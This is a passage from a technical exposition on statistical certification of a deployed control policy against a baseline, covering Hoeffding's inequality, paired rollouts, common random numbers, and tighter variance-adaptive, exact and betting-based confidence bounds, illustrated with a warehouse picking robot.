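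Their caution is justified, because a bootstrap on 15 tasks can only reflect the variation among those 15 tasks. Hoeffding's inequality does not use the observed spread. With an observed difference of zero, it gives a U of about 0.26 for 90 independent pairs but about 0.63 for 15. Shihab and colleagues estimate that a proper test needs 10 to 100 times as many tasks, or 150 to 1,500.

### A fixed list or a sample of tasks

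The right count also depends on the claim. Suppose the claim is only about an agent's average performance on 15 particular tasks. The tasks are then fixed, and only the runs are random. If the evaluator freezes the agent, resets it after each run and runs every task six times, the 90 returns are independent given the list of tasks. Success probabilities differ from task to task, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require them to be equal, so all 90 runs count. This holds even if the developers tuned the agent on these tasks, because the claim is only about these tasks.

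A claim about future customers needs tasks drawn at random from what customers will ask. Shihab and colleagues used the first 15 of the benchmark's 115 tasks and say they claim nothing about the other 100. Clustering can't fix this, since it corrects for having few tasks but not for how they were chosen. For the warehouse, a list of 200 standard test items can support a certificate about those items, but not about the network's value, which was defined over the usual mix of orders.

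### Separate or paired rollouts

The evaluator can give each controller its own random batch of orders, or have both controllers attempt the same orders. In a paired design, the difference D = G_b − G_d has expected value L whether or not the two returns depend on each other, so pairing changes only how much D varies.

To see by how much, subtract the means:

D − L = (G_b − V_b) − (G_d − V_d)

Squaring both sides and taking expectations gives

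Var(D) = Var(G_b) + Var(G_d) − 2Cov(G_b, G_d)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two controllers tend to succeed on the same orders. It is zero with separate batches. Hong and colleagues subtract the same covariance term when they compare two models on one dataset.

For success-or-failure returns, Var(D) equals the share of orders on which the controllers get different results, minus L². With success rates of 92% and 90%, it depends on how the failures overlap:

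| Failures of the two controllers | Orders with different results | Cov(G_b, G_d) | Var(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network fails wherever the baseline does, and on 2% more | 2% | 0.072 | 0.020 |
| Most failures in common | 4% | 0.062 | 0.040 |
| Unrelated | 16.4% | 0 | 0.164 |
| None in common | 18% | −0.008 | 0.180 |

If the controllers disagree on 4% of orders, 1,000 pairs estimate L as precisely as about 4,100 rollouts of each controller on separate orders. Pairing doesn't change the precision if their failures are unrelated or if one controller always gets the same return. If they never fail on the same order, pairing raises the variance, but only by 10%. At these success rates, pairing can help much more than it can hurt.

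Pairing can do more harm when both controllers often fail. Suppose half of all items lie label up, the baseline can pick only those, and the network can pick only the others. Each controller succeeds half the time, but D is always 1 or −1, so its variance is 1, compared with 0.5 for separate batches. Pairing can at most double the variance.

Pairing can give a smaller U only if the bound depends on the variance, and Hoeffding's inequality does not. Separate batches also let the evaluator reuse old baseline rollouts, or run the network more often than the baseline, which takes more compute.

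### Common random numbers

Sharing the order is the simplest case of a simulation technique called common random numbers, which gives both alternatives the same random events. In a simulator the evaluator can also share how the items slip, when the camera lags and which motor commands arrive late. Write ω for all the shared randomness, and m_b(ω) and m_d(ω) for the average return of each policy under ω. If the remaining randomness is independent between the two rollouts, then

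Cov(G_b, G_d) = Cov(m_b(ω), m_d(ω))

Pairing therefore helps exactly when conditions that suit one policy tend to suit the other.

Sakib measured how much shared events matter for a language-model agent with 2 billion parameters. The agent handled customer requests in a simulated back office where tools failed at random. For each of 16 tasks, he drew eight schedules of tool faults and ran the agent eight times under each. The schedule explained 33% to 38% of the variance in reward on a given task at the start of training, and it explained 44% to 53% by the end. He calls this fraction the luck share, λ.

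For two rollouts of the same policy on the same task, a shared schedule multiplies the variance of their difference by 1 − λ. At λ = 0.35, an evaluator without shared schedules would need about 1.5 times as many pairs for the same precision. The reduction may be smaller for two different policies, because a fault that makes one fail may not affect the other. Sakib compared rollouts of a single policy during training, so his figures don't show how much shared schedules would help in certifying a replacement policy.

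Sharing a schedule across rollouts makes one policy's value harder to estimate. Eight rollouts of a task under one schedule with λ = 0.35 estimate the average reward only as well as about 2.3 rollouts under separate schedules, by the formula for clusters. The evaluator should therefore use the same schedule for both policies in a pair and draw a new one for each pair. If a simulator restarts from the same seed for all 1,000 pairs, the evaluator has sampled the environment's randomness only once.

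Giving both rollouts the same seed often isn't enough to match their random events, because a simulator usually takes random numbers from one sequence. If the network makes one extra tool call, it uses up an extra number, and every later event in its rollout gets a different number from the corresponding event in the baseline's. Sakib avoids this by keying each event's random number to the tool, the resource and how many times the agent has used that tool on that resource. The second attempt to open a given customer's record therefore gets the same number in both rollouts, no matter what happened in between. Free text isn't part of the key, so an agent can't avoid an outage by rewording its request.

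The two rollouts can still diverge, because the same random number can have a different effect if one agent has already changed a record or triggered a rate limit. This is appropriate, since the policies' own actions cause those differences.

### Which randomness the policies can share

Sharing keeps the expected value of D equal to L if each policy, taken separately, still faces the same distribution of events as in deployment. The evaluator can therefore share events that arise outside the policies, such as the choice of order, the starting position of the items, tool outages and random grading errors, if it draws them at their normal rates. Sakib keeps each agent's own random choices independent, but an evaluator may also share the random numbers behind those choices if each policy still picks its actions with its usual probabilities.

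Responses to a policy's actions must be generated separately for each policy. If an evaluator recorded a customer's replies to the baseline agent and played them back to the new agent, the customer would answer questions that the new agent never asked, and the resulting returns would be poor evidence of the new agent's value. The evaluator can still give both agents a customer with the same request and personality.

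On the real arm, the second controller must not start with a bin that the first has disturbed, so the staff have to put the items back as they were or use separate batches. Alternating which controller goes first would spread the disadvantage of a disturbed bin evenly, but both would then spend half the test on such bins, which may not occur in normal work. Some randomness can't be controlled, such as the exact friction of a cardboard box or the sampling inside a cloud model that accepts no seed. It stays independent between the two rollouts, which limits the gain from pairing but doesn't invalidate the certificate.

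## Computing the bound and the number of rollouts

When the test ends, the evaluator has a list of returns for each controller. The observed loss, L̂, is the baseline's average return minus the deployed policy's average return. Chance can make L̂ smaller than the true loss L, so the evaluator adds a half-width to L̂ and reports the sum as U. Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width that is large enough for every return distribution within the known limits.

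Hoeffding published the inequality in 1963 in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (reprinted in 1994). According to Bentkus's *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (2004), nobody improved the paper's results until 1995, when Talagrand inserted missing factors into two of them.

A comparison of two policies needs the form in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, where every variable can have its own limits. Let X_1, …, X_n be independent, with X_i always between a_i and b_i, and let S be their sum. Then for any t > 0,

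P(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/C), where C = Σ(b_i − a_i)²

### Why the inequality holds

*Introduction to Concentration Inequalities* (2019) follows the standard proof, which has four steps:

1. Pick a number s > 0. The sum exceeds its expected value by at least t exactly when e^(s(S − E[S])) is at least e^(st).
2. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative variable with average A reaches a level c with probability at most A/c. The probability in question is therefore at most E[e^(s(S − E[S]))]/e^(st).
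3. The variables are independent, so this expectation is a product with one factor per variable. By Hoeffding's lemma, a variable with range r = b − a has a factor of at most e^(s²r²/8).
4. Multiplying the factors gives a bound of e^(−st + s²C/8). It is smallest at s = 4t/C, where it equals e^(−2t²/C).

The lemma uses the limits on the return. A variable that stays inside an interval of length r has a variance of at most r²/4, which it reaches by taking each endpoint half the time. The logarithm of the variable's factor in step 3, as a function of s, has value zero and slope zero at s = 0. Its second derivative is the variance of a reweighted version of the variable, which lies in the same interval, so it is at most r²/4. Integrating twice shows that the logarithm is at most s²r²/8.

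The best s depends on t and the limits. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that it does not depend on the sample. The evaluator can therefore fix the whole formula before the first rollout. But the lemma always allows for the largest possible variance, so the half-width is the same however much the returns vary. Bounds that adapt to the variance can be tighter when the two policies usually agree.

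### The bound for two separate batches

Suppose the evaluator runs the baseline on n_b orders and the deployed policy on n_d other orders. U is too small if L̂ falls too far below L, so the quantity to control is

L − L̂ = (V_b − average of G_b) + (average of G_d − V_d)

Each baseline return enters this sum as −G_b/n_b, which has a range of R/n_b. Each return of the deployed policy enters as G_d/n_d, with a range of R/n_d. Adding up the squared ranges gives

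C = n_b(R/n_b)² + n_d(R/n_d)² = R²(1/n_b + 1/n_d)

Setting exp(−2t²/C) equal to δ and solving for t gives the half-width, so the loss bound is

U = L̂ + R √[(ln(1/δ)/2)(1/n_b + 1/n_d)]

With n rollouts of each policy, the half-width is R√(ln(1/δ)/n).

In the forum thread *Hoeffding inequality for the difference of two sample means?*, JanO quotes the same result from Hoeffding's paper for returns between 0 and 1 and asks how it follows from the inequality for a single average. It follows by treating every return as a separate variable with its own range, as above.

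In the warehouse, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, so ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Suppose the baseline succeeds on 900 of 1,000 orders and the network on 890 of another 1,000. The observed loss is 0.01 and the half-width is 0.055, so U is about 0.065. This exceeds the tolerance of 0.05, so the network is not certified. If the evaluator had planned 2,000 rollouts of each policy and seen the same success rates, the half-width would have been 0.039 and U about 0.049, which is within the tolerance.

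The evaluator has to choose between 1,000 and 2,000 rollouts per policy before the test. Adding another 1,000 after a failure gives the network a second chance to pass, which this formula doesn't account for. With 1,000 rollouts each, the half-width alone exceeds the tolerance, so the network could have passed only by succeeding on at least 5 more orders than the baseline.

Robotics researchers usually have much less data. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, note that researchers commonly test robot policies with fewer than 50 rollouts. With 50 rollouts of each policy, the half-width is 0.24.

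### Three other ways to use Hoeffding's inequality

The evaluator may know the baseline's value exactly, bound each policy separately, or have paired rollouts. The table compares these cases with the direct bound above, for R = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Method | Half-width | Half-width at n = 1,000 | n for a half-width of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known baseline value | R√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) | 0.039 | 600 rollouts |
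| Direct difference, separate batches | R√(ln(1/δ)/n) | 0.055 | 1,199 of each policy |
| Paired differences | R√(2 ln(1/δ)/n) | 0.077 | 2,397 pairs |
| Two separate bounds at δ/2 | R√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) | 0.086 | 2,952 of each policy |

If the baseline's value V_b is known exactly, only the deployed policy's returns are random, and 600 rollouts are enough. This is about a quarter of the 2,398 rollouts that the direct difference needs in total. Few baselines meet this condition, but one example is a policy whose value in a simulator can be calculated.

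**Two separate bounds.** Vincent and colleagues used this method to compare two robot policies, RT-2 and VC-1, in three settings. They computed a lower limit on RT-2's success rate and an upper limit on VC-1's, each at 97.5% confidence. RT-2's lower limit was above VC-1's upper limit in every setting, so they concluded that RT-2 was better. For a certificate, U is the baseline's upper limit minus the deployed policy's lower limit, as with reused baseline logs.

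The result is 57% wider than the direct bound, mostly because adding the two half-widths allows for worst-case errors in both averages at once, which rarely happens when the errors are independent. The direct bound combines the half-widths by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Splitting δ in two widens the result a little more.

The separate bounds also tell us about each policy alone. Vincent and colleagues argue that it isn't enough to know which policy is better, since two poor policies can differ by as much as two good ones. With 2,952 rollouts of each controller and an observed success rate of 90% for the network, the warehouse could also state that V_d is at least 0.875. This bound may justify the extra rollouts if the warehouse has to promise customers a minimum success rate.

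Vincent and colleagues compute their limits with a bound designed for success-or-failure results, which is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality. In another experiment, a robot that pours ice into a sink succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts, and their lower limit on its success rate was 0.641. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.587 for the same data. If a user required a success rate of 60%, the robot would pass only with their bound.

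The paired difference D = G_b − G_d lies between −R and R, so its range is 2R. The Hoeffding bound on the mean of D has a half-width √2 times that of the direct bound with the same number of rollouts. Hoeffding's inequality does not use the correlation between the two returns, so the bound must cover the worst case, in which pairing doubles the variance.

The evaluator can't avoid the factor of √2 by applying the formula for separate batches to paired data. In the worst case, each controller succeeds on the half of orders where the other fails. With many pairs, the formula would then give a U below L about 4.2% of the time at δ = 0.05, which is within the 5% limit. At δ = 0.01, it would do so about 1.6% of the time, which exceeds the 1% limit and breaks the guarantee. An evaluator who expects to use Hoeffding's inequality should therefore run separate batches, and should run pairs only if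 the analysis can use the agreement between the controllers.

All the figures in the table are for one-sided bounds, but ready-made software often returns two-sided intervals. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2022) gives the two-sided form of Hoeffding's interval, with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). The certificate doesn't need a lower limit on L, and using the two-sided version would raise the number of rollouts needed for each controller from 1,199 to 1,476.

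### How many rollouts make a pass likely

A valid bound makes false certificates rare, but a network that is good enough can still easily fail the test. With 1,199 rollouts of each controller, the half-width is 0.05, so the network passes only if it does at least as well as the baseline in the test. If the two are equally good, it passes only about half the time.

To plan for a likely pass, let h be the half-width and β the acceptable chance of failing to certify a network whose true loss is L, where L is below ε. The network fails if L̂ + h > ε, or equivalently if

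L̂ − L > ε − L − h

Hoeffding's inequality limits errors in this direction too. With n rollouts of each policy, the probability is at most exp(−n(ε − L − h)²/R²). Setting this equal to β and substituting h = R√(ln(1/δ)/n) gives

n = R²(√ln(1/δ) + √ln(1/β))² / (ε − L)²

If the network is exactly as good as the baseline and β = 0.2, this is about 3,600 rollouts of each controller, three times the 1,199 above. At up to 60 seconds per order, each controller needs up to 60 hours on the arm.

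The formula is cautious because it uses Hoeffding's inequality twice, once for U and once for the plan. Only U has to be distribution-free. If the plan's assumptions are wrong, the network passes less often than the evaluator hoped, but the 5% limit on false certificates still holds. The evaluator can therefore plan with a normal approximation and a guess at the success rates. The last column below shows the result for a baseline that succeeds on 90% of orders.

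| True loss L | n of each policy, from the formula | n of each policy, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 1,837 | about 880 |
| 0 | 3,599 | about 1,740 |
| 0.01 | 5,623 | about 2,740 |
| 0.02 | 9,997 | about 4,910 |
| 0.04 | 89,968 | about 44,800 |

Both columns give an 80% chance of a pass and use the same Hoeffding bound for U. The number of rollouts rises steeply as the true loss approaches the tolerance, because the gap between the true loss and the tolerance has to hold both the half-width and the random error. A network with a true loss of 0.04 is within a tolerance of 0.05, but few warehouses would run 45,000 test orders with each controller to certify it, and improving the network is usually cheaper.

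In the example that passed with 2,000 rollouts of each controller, the observed loss was 0.01. If the true loss was also 0.01, the chance of a pass was only about 55%.

The guess at L can come from the engineer's development rollouts. If the engineer used them to choose the network, they are likely to understate the loss, so the evaluator should plan for a somewhat larger one. A separate pilot of 200 fresh orders per controller gives a fairer but rough guess, with a standard error of about 0.03. The evaluator can't include the pilot returns in the final test, because they influenced its sample size.

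### Range, tolerance and confidence

For a half-width equal to the tolerance, the direct bound needs

n = (R/ε)² ln(1/δ)

rollouts of each policy. Only the ratio of R to ε matters, so changing the units from dollars to cents has no effect. For a task with returns between 0 and 200 and a half-width of 5, the ratio is 40 and n is 4,794. A success-or-failure task with a half-width of 0.025 has the same ratio and needs the same number. Halving the half-width always takes four times as many rollouts.

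Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra rollouts than reducing ε. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises n from 1,199 to 1,843. Lowering δ to 0.001 raises n to 2,764, so 2.3 times the rollouts make the limit on the probability of a false certificate fifty times lower. If a false certificate would do serious harm, extra rollouts are usually better used to lower δ than to lower ε.

A large R can make Hoeffding's inequality useless. A failed pick costs about 2 dollars, so a tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to 10 cents per order. If the warehouse scores orders in dollars and a crash can cost 5,000 dollars, then R/ε is about 50,000, and the formula requires 7.5 billion rollouts of each controller. Much of that number is due to the looseness of the formula, since the tightest possible bound needs about 150,000 rollouts for the same range and tolerance if all of them are perfect. That is still a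 lot, so the warehouse could certify ordinary success separately and limit crashes by other means, such as a mechanical stop that keeps the arm away from the conveyor.

### When one policy costs more to run

Equal batches give the smallest half-width for a given total number of rollouts. They are not the cheapest choice if one policy costs more per rollout. Let c_b and c_d be the costs of one rollout of the baseline and the deployed policy. The half-width depends only on 1/n_b + 1/n_d, and for a fixed value of this sum the total cost c_b n_b + c_d n_d is lowest when

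n_d/n_b = √(c_b/c_d)

Suppose each test order costs 2.5 cents in electricity and wear, and the baseline's cloud model adds 20 cents. A baseline rollout then costs nine times as much as one of the network, so the evaluator should run the network three times as often. A half-width of 0.05 requires 799 rollouts of the baseline and 2,397 of the network, which together cost about 240 dollars. Equal batches of 1,199 rollouts would cost about 300 dollars.

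Unequal batches save at most half the resources that equal batches use. The saving approaches half when one policy takes almost no resources to run, but the other policy still needs at least 600 rollouts for a half-width of 0.05, which is the number needed when the baseline value is known.

Old baseline logs can provide baseline rollouts with little extra work. If the warehouse has 10,000 logged orders that meet the conditions for reuse, the direct bound requires 638 fresh rollouts of the network, compared with 1,391 for two separate bounds.

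Like the separate bounds, the direct bound is valid even if the engineer trained the network on those logs, because the ceiling on the factors of the fresh returns in step 3 of the proof doesn't depend on the logs. The evaluator still has to choose both batch sizes without looking at the logged returns.

### t-intervals and the bootstrap

Most statistics software would compute a t-interval, which gives a much smaller U. This U is L̂ plus a constant times the estimated standard error of L̂, where the constant is about 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound with a large sample. For 900 and 890 successes out of 1,000, U would be 0.033 instead of 0.065, so the network would pass easily. With the same success rates, about 320 rollouts of each controller would have been enough to pass.

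The smaller figure is probably sound, though this judgement applies only to these data. Each controller failed at least 100 times, so the normal approximation behind the t-interval is good and the interval's real failure probability is close to 5%.

The t-interval can be badly wrong when failures are rare and rollouts are few. Suppose the baseline never fails and the network fails on slightly more than 5% of orders, too often to be certified. With 30 rollouts of each, there is about a 21% chance that the network doesn't fail in the test. The t-interval then shrinks to a single point, as it did for the identical crash-free returns, and gives U = 0, so the network is falsely certified. Hoeffding's inequality gives U = 0.32 for the same rollouts.

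The bootstrap has the same weakness, even though it doesn't assume a normal distribution. Resampling 30 successes can only produce successes, so in this example the usual percentile bootstrap also gives U = 0 and also issues a false certificate 21% of the time.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) use a t-interval for a similar test in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train a language model to be helpful while keeping its responses harmless, as scored by a learned cost model. They release the trained model only if an upper bound on its average cost, computed from 4,000 held-out prompts, is low enough. Their proof that unsafe models rarely pass assumes normally distributed scores. They note that normality is a reasonable approximation for the average in large samples, and an appendix gives the version with Hoeffding's inequality.

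With 4,000 prompts and their δ of 0.1, Hoeffding's half-width would be 1.7% of the range of the cost. That may be narrow enough, but a learned cost model has no natural upper limit. Capping its output could hide the most harmful responses, so someone would have to build a limit into the cost itself.

Chittepu and colleagues also ran the procedure 30 times, and it never returned an unsafe model. But all 30 candidates passed the test, so none was unsafe, and the runs didn't test whether the t-interval would let an unsafe model through. A better check would be to count how many candidates just beyond the safety limit pass.

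An evaluator who uses a t-interval or a bootstrap should describe the 5% as approximate and choose the method before the test. Computing all three bounds and reporting the smallest would weaken even the guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, because the smallest bound is too low whenever any of the three is too low.

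## Tighter bounds when the policies usually agree

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same half-width whether two controllers disagree on every order or on hardly any. Suppose the evaluator runs both warehouse controllers on the same 1,000 orders. The network alone fails on 20 orders, the baseline alone fails on 10, and they get the same result on the other 970. The difference D = G_b − G_d is then 1 on 20 orders, −1 on 10 and 0 on the rest, so the observed loss L̂ is 0.01.

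At δ = 0.05, the paired Hoeffding bound is 0.087, too large for a tolerance of 0.05. It allows for the worst-case variance of 1, but the observed variance is about 0.03. A t-interval uses this smaller variance and gives 0.019, but it has no finite-sample guarantee. Several bounds have this guarantee and come much closer to 0.019.

### Empirical Bernstein

The empirical Bernstein bound replaces the worst-case variance with an estimate from the data. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, give the version that Maurer and Pontil published in 2009. Paired differences have a range of 2R, so the one-sided form is

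U = L̂ + √(2s² ln(2/δ)/n) + 14R ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

where s² is the sample variance of D and n is the number of pairs. The three terms are:

- The observed loss, 0.010.
- The variance term, 0.015. It shrinks with the square root of n, like Hoeffding's half-width, but it is proportional to the observed standard deviation.
- The range term, 0.017. It does not depend on the observed variance, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

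Together they give U = 0.042, so the network passes.

The formula has ln(2/δ) where Hoeffding's has ln(1/δ) because it allows half of δ for the average of D being too low and half for s² being too low.

The range term accounts for disagreements that did not appear in the 1,000 orders. If the controllers had agreed on every order, the bound would still be 0.017, whereas a t-interval would give U = 0. If the evaluator knew the true variance, they could use Bernstein's original inequality, whose range term is less than a quarter as large.

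### Counting the two kinds of disagreement

With success-or-failure returns, the evaluator can skip the variance and work with counts. Let p₁ be the probability that only the network fails on an order, and p₂ the probability that only the baseline fails. Orders on which both succeed or both fail contribute nothing to the loss, so

L = p₁ − p₂

An upper limit on p₁ minus a lower limit on p₂ is therefore an upper limit on L. The Clopper-Pearson interval gives exact limits for each probability. The upper limit on p₁ is 0.0307, the largest value at which 20 or fewer such failures in 1,000 orders would have a probability of at least δ/2, or 2.5%. The lower limit on p₂ is 0.0048, the smallest value at which 10 or more would have at least that probability. The difference gives U = 0.026.

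The chance that either limit fails is at most 5%, even though the two counts depend on each other. If the evaluator ignored the baseline's failures and used the whole 5% for the limit on p₁, U would be 0.029.

Exact limits also help with separate batches. In the earlier example with 900 and 890 successes out of 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality gave a U of 0.065 and the network failed. Clopper-Pearson limits on the two success rates, at 2.5% each, give 0.049, which is just small enough to pass.

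Pairing helps much more. If the true loss is 0.01 and the controllers disagree on 3% of orders, the network has an 80% chance of passing with about 300 pairs and the Clopper-Pearson bound. Separate batches with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 2,740 rollouts of each controller for the same true loss.

The 30 disagreements also show how a certificate differs from a significance test. If the two controllers were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability that the network fails in at least 20 of the 30 would be 0.049. The network is therefore significantly worse than the baseline in a one-sided test at the 5% level. It still qualifies for the certificate because the loss, though very probably real, is also very probably below 0.05.

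Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use this test on disagreements to decide whether a self-improving system should adopt a change. They compared an updated image classifier with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. Only the update was right on 3,941 draws and only the parent on 954, so they adopted the update. For the next candidate, the counts were 401 and 405, so they kept its parent. The test suits their purpose, which is to find improvements. It can't check a tolerance of 0.05, because it discards the pairs that agree, which are needed to calculate how often the controllers disagree.

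### Betting against a candidate loss

Clopper-Pearson limits work only for counts. A betting bound works for any return within known limits, and on these data it is about as tight. For each candidate loss m, the evaluator plays a game. The starting wealth is 1. Before each pair, the evaluator chooses a bet size λ, and after seeing D_i multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(m − D_i)

The wealth grows when the network does better than a loss of m and shrinks when it does worse. If the true loss is m, then D_i has mean m and the factor has mean 1, so the expected final wealth is 1. If the true loss is larger than m, the expected final wealth is below 1. The evaluator rejects m if the final wealth is at least 1/δ = 20. By Markov's inequality, this happens with a probability of at most 5% when the true loss is m or more.

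For a fixed bet, the final wealth rises with m, so an evaluator who rejects one candidate also rejects every larger one. U is the smallest rejected candidate, so it is below the true loss only if the evaluator has rejected the true loss, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Suppose the evaluator fixed λ = 1/2 before the test. For m = 0.0254, the wealth develops as follows.

| Result of the pair | Factor | Number of pairs | Combined effect |
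|---|---|---|---|
| Same result | 1.0127 | 970 | × 207,000 |
| Only the baseline fails | 1.5127 | 10 | × 63 |
| Only the network fails | 0.5127 | 20 | × 0.0000016 |

The final wealth is 20.5, just enough to reject. At m = 0.025 it is 16.8, which isn't enough, so U is about 0.025. The evaluator only needs to play the game at the tolerance, m = 0.05, to decide on the certificate, and the wealth there reaches about 4.3 million.

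The wealth can't go negative, because Markov's inequality doesn't apply to negative values. D can be as high as 1, so λ can be at most 1/(1 − m). λ = 1/2 is always within this limit.

### Why bets may depend only on the past

The evaluator may change λ from pair to pair and base it on everything seen so far. Given the earlier pairs, λ is a fixed number, so the next factor still has mean 1 if the true loss is m. This fails if λ depends on the result being bet on.

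Suppose the two controllers are equally good, so the true loss is m = 0, but the evaluator sees each result before betting. The evaluator could bet 1/2 on each pair in which only the baseline fails and nothing on the others. Each of these bets multiplies the wealth by 1.5, so eight of them raise it above 25. The evaluator would then reject the true loss and conclude that the network is better than the baseline.

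Choosing one λ for the whole test after seeing all the results is a milder form of the same mistake, but it still invalidates the guarantee. In this dataset, the best fixed λ in hindsight is about 0.37, which lowers U only from 0.025 to 0.024.

### How large to bet

For small bets, the logarithm of the final wealth is approximately

λn(m − L̂) − λ²ns²/2

The first part is the gain from a true loss below m. The second is the cost of fluctuations, which grows with the square of the bet. Setting the expression equal to ln(1/δ) and solving for m gives

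m = L̂ + ln(1/δ)/(λn) + λs²/2

This is smallest when λ = √(2 ln(1/δ)/(ns²)), or about 0.45 if the controllers disagree on 3% of orders. The table shows what other fixed bets would have given on the 1,000 pairs.

| Bet λ | U |
|---|---|
| 0.077 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 |
| 0.37 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.042 |

The first bet uses the largest possible variance in the formula. *Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals* (Mathieu, 2025) uses bets of this kind and finds that they improve on Hoeffding's width by a factor of up to two. Here the half-width falls from 0.077 to 0.040. The paper also allows a constant that enlarges the bets if the user expects little variation. A bad constant widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it.

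Waudby-Smith and Ramdas replace s² in the formula with an estimate from the earlier pairs. A common version starts with one made-up observation that sets the first estimate to the worst case. In the warehouse, the first bet would be 0.077, and after 32 agreeing pairs it would be about 0.45. The evaluator doesn't have to guess the rate of disagreement, but the early pairs add little evidence because the bets on them are small.

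Another option is to divide the starting wealth among several fixed bets and add up the results. An average of fair games is a fair game, so the threshold stays at 20. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues divide the wealth equally among bets of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. On the warehouse data, this mixture gives a U of 0.027, slightly above the 0.025 from a single well-guessed bet.

A mixture of bets doesn't always do better than a fixed bet. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, every observation was 1 or −1 and the true average gain was 0.10. With at most 512 observations, a fixed bet of 0.2 detected the gain 28.7% of the time and a mixture of six bets 25.6%. Wu and colleagues calculated that no valid test could exceed 73.3%. The fixed bet was too large for such noisy data, so the logarithm of the wealth fell slightly on average even though the gain was real.

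### How good betting bounds can get

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas showed in simulations that betting intervals are narrower than older ones, and Shekhar and Ramdas set out to explain why. They first compared the widths for very large samples. The leading term of a one-sided betting bound is at most √(2 ln(1/δ)) standard errors, compared with √(2 ln(2/δ)) for empirical Bernstein, because betting doesn't need to set aside part of δ for a separate estimate of the variance. At δ = 0.05 these are 2.45 and 2.72 standard errors. The betting bound also has no separate range term, which matters more in samples of ordinary size.

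They then proved a lower limit on the width of any valid interval. A method can exclude a candidate mean m only if the data can distinguish the true distribution from every distribution with mean m. The lower limit is therefore stated in terms of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how quickly data distinguish two distributions. The width of the betting interval is at most twice an expression of the same form, with an extra term of order (ln n)/n inside it. "Near-optimal" here therefore means within a factor of about two, and newer methods have closed part of that gap.

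### Betting with a deadline

In a test with a fixed number of pairs, it only matters whether the wealth ends at 20 or more. Finishing with 19 is no better than finishing with 0, and an evaluator who finishes with 4 million has taken more risk than necessary. The best bet therefore depends on how much more wealth is needed and how many pairs are left.

A gambler with wealth 1 bets on two tosses of a fair coin and wants to finish with at least 4/3. If he always bets a third of his wealth on heads, he succeeds only when both tosses are heads. He does better by betting a third on the first toss and stopping if he wins. If he loses, he bets his remaining 2/3 on the second toss. This plan succeeds in three of the four possible outcomes, which is the best any strategy can do in a fair game, because Markov's inequality limits the chance of reaching 4/3 to 3/4.

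Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, apply this idea to confidence intervals. After every observation their method recalculates the bet as

λ = √(2 ln(target/wealth)/(observations left × estimated variance))

up to a cap, and it stops betting once the wealth reaches the target. In one of their examples, an ordinary Bernstein test reached the required wealth partway through the data and then lost it again. The recalculating version stopped in time. They prove that a recalculating version of Hoeffding's test rejects whenever the ordinary one does.

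Voráček and Orabona's main experiments used 1,000 repetitions on several distributions. With 30 success-or-failure results, STaR-Bets gave intervals arguably better than Clopper-Pearson's and much better than those from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's older betting method. With 1,000 results, its intervals stayed close to optimal, while the older method's were still clearly wider. A t-interval was shorter in one of the tests, but it contained the true mean much less often than it should have. The proof about width covers the version without recalculation, and Voráček and Orabona leave open how much the recalculation helps.

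STaR-Bets can beat Clopper-Pearson, which the STaR-Bets paper calls the best deterministic interval for counts, probably because STaR-Bets depends on the random order of the results as well as on the count. Shuffling the same 1,000 pairs would give a different U. An evaluator who uses changing bets should therefore keep the pairs in the order in which they ran, because the guarantee no longer holds if the evaluator is free to reshuffle until the network passes.

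### Gaffke's bound

Gaffke's bound doesn't depend on the order of the observations. The evaluator adds one invented observation with D = 1, the highest possible value, then draws random weights for the 1,001 observations, with every combination that adds up to 1 equally likely. The evaluator computes the weighted average, repeats this many thousands of times with new weights, and takes the 95th percentile of the averages as U.

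On the warehouse data this gives about 0.020, the smallest of the guaranteed bounds calculated here and just above the t-interval's 0.019. Clopper-Pearson limits give a larger bound, 0.026, mainly because they allow for bad luck in both counts at once.

Vlassis and Thomas prove that the bound holds for independent draws, and the randomised improvement by Ming and colleagues changes little in practice. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) ran both versions in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* and found that the limits coincide whenever they lie within the range of the observed data.

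Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas point out that Gaffke's interval can fail if the observations aren't independent, even if each has the right mean given the earlier ones. This could happen if the evaluator chose later test conditions based on earlier results and reweighted the returns to keep the average correct. A betting bound would still be valid then, because it needs only the right mean at each step. Either method works if fresh orders are drawn at random with a full reset between them.

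### Gaussian-efficient betting

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas wanted a betting method whose bound narrows to the width of the normal approximation in large samples. For a one-sided bound at δ = 0.05, that width is 1.645 standard errors, compared with 2.45 for the fixed-horizon bets of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas.

Their starting point is the strongest test for normally distributed data, which looks only at the final average. At any moment during such a test, one can calculate the probability that it will end in rejection if m is the true loss. At the start this is 5%, and a wealth of 1 is also 5% of the target of 20. They choose each bet so that wealth, as a share p of the target, follows this probability. The bet is

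λ = ψ(p)/√(observations left × estimated variance)

where ψ(p) is the height of the standard normal curve at its p-quantile, divided by p. STaR-Bets has √(2 ln(1/p)) in the same place. At the start of the test, ψ is 2.06 and the STaR factor is 2.45. When the wealth is halfway to the target, they are 0.80 and 1.18.

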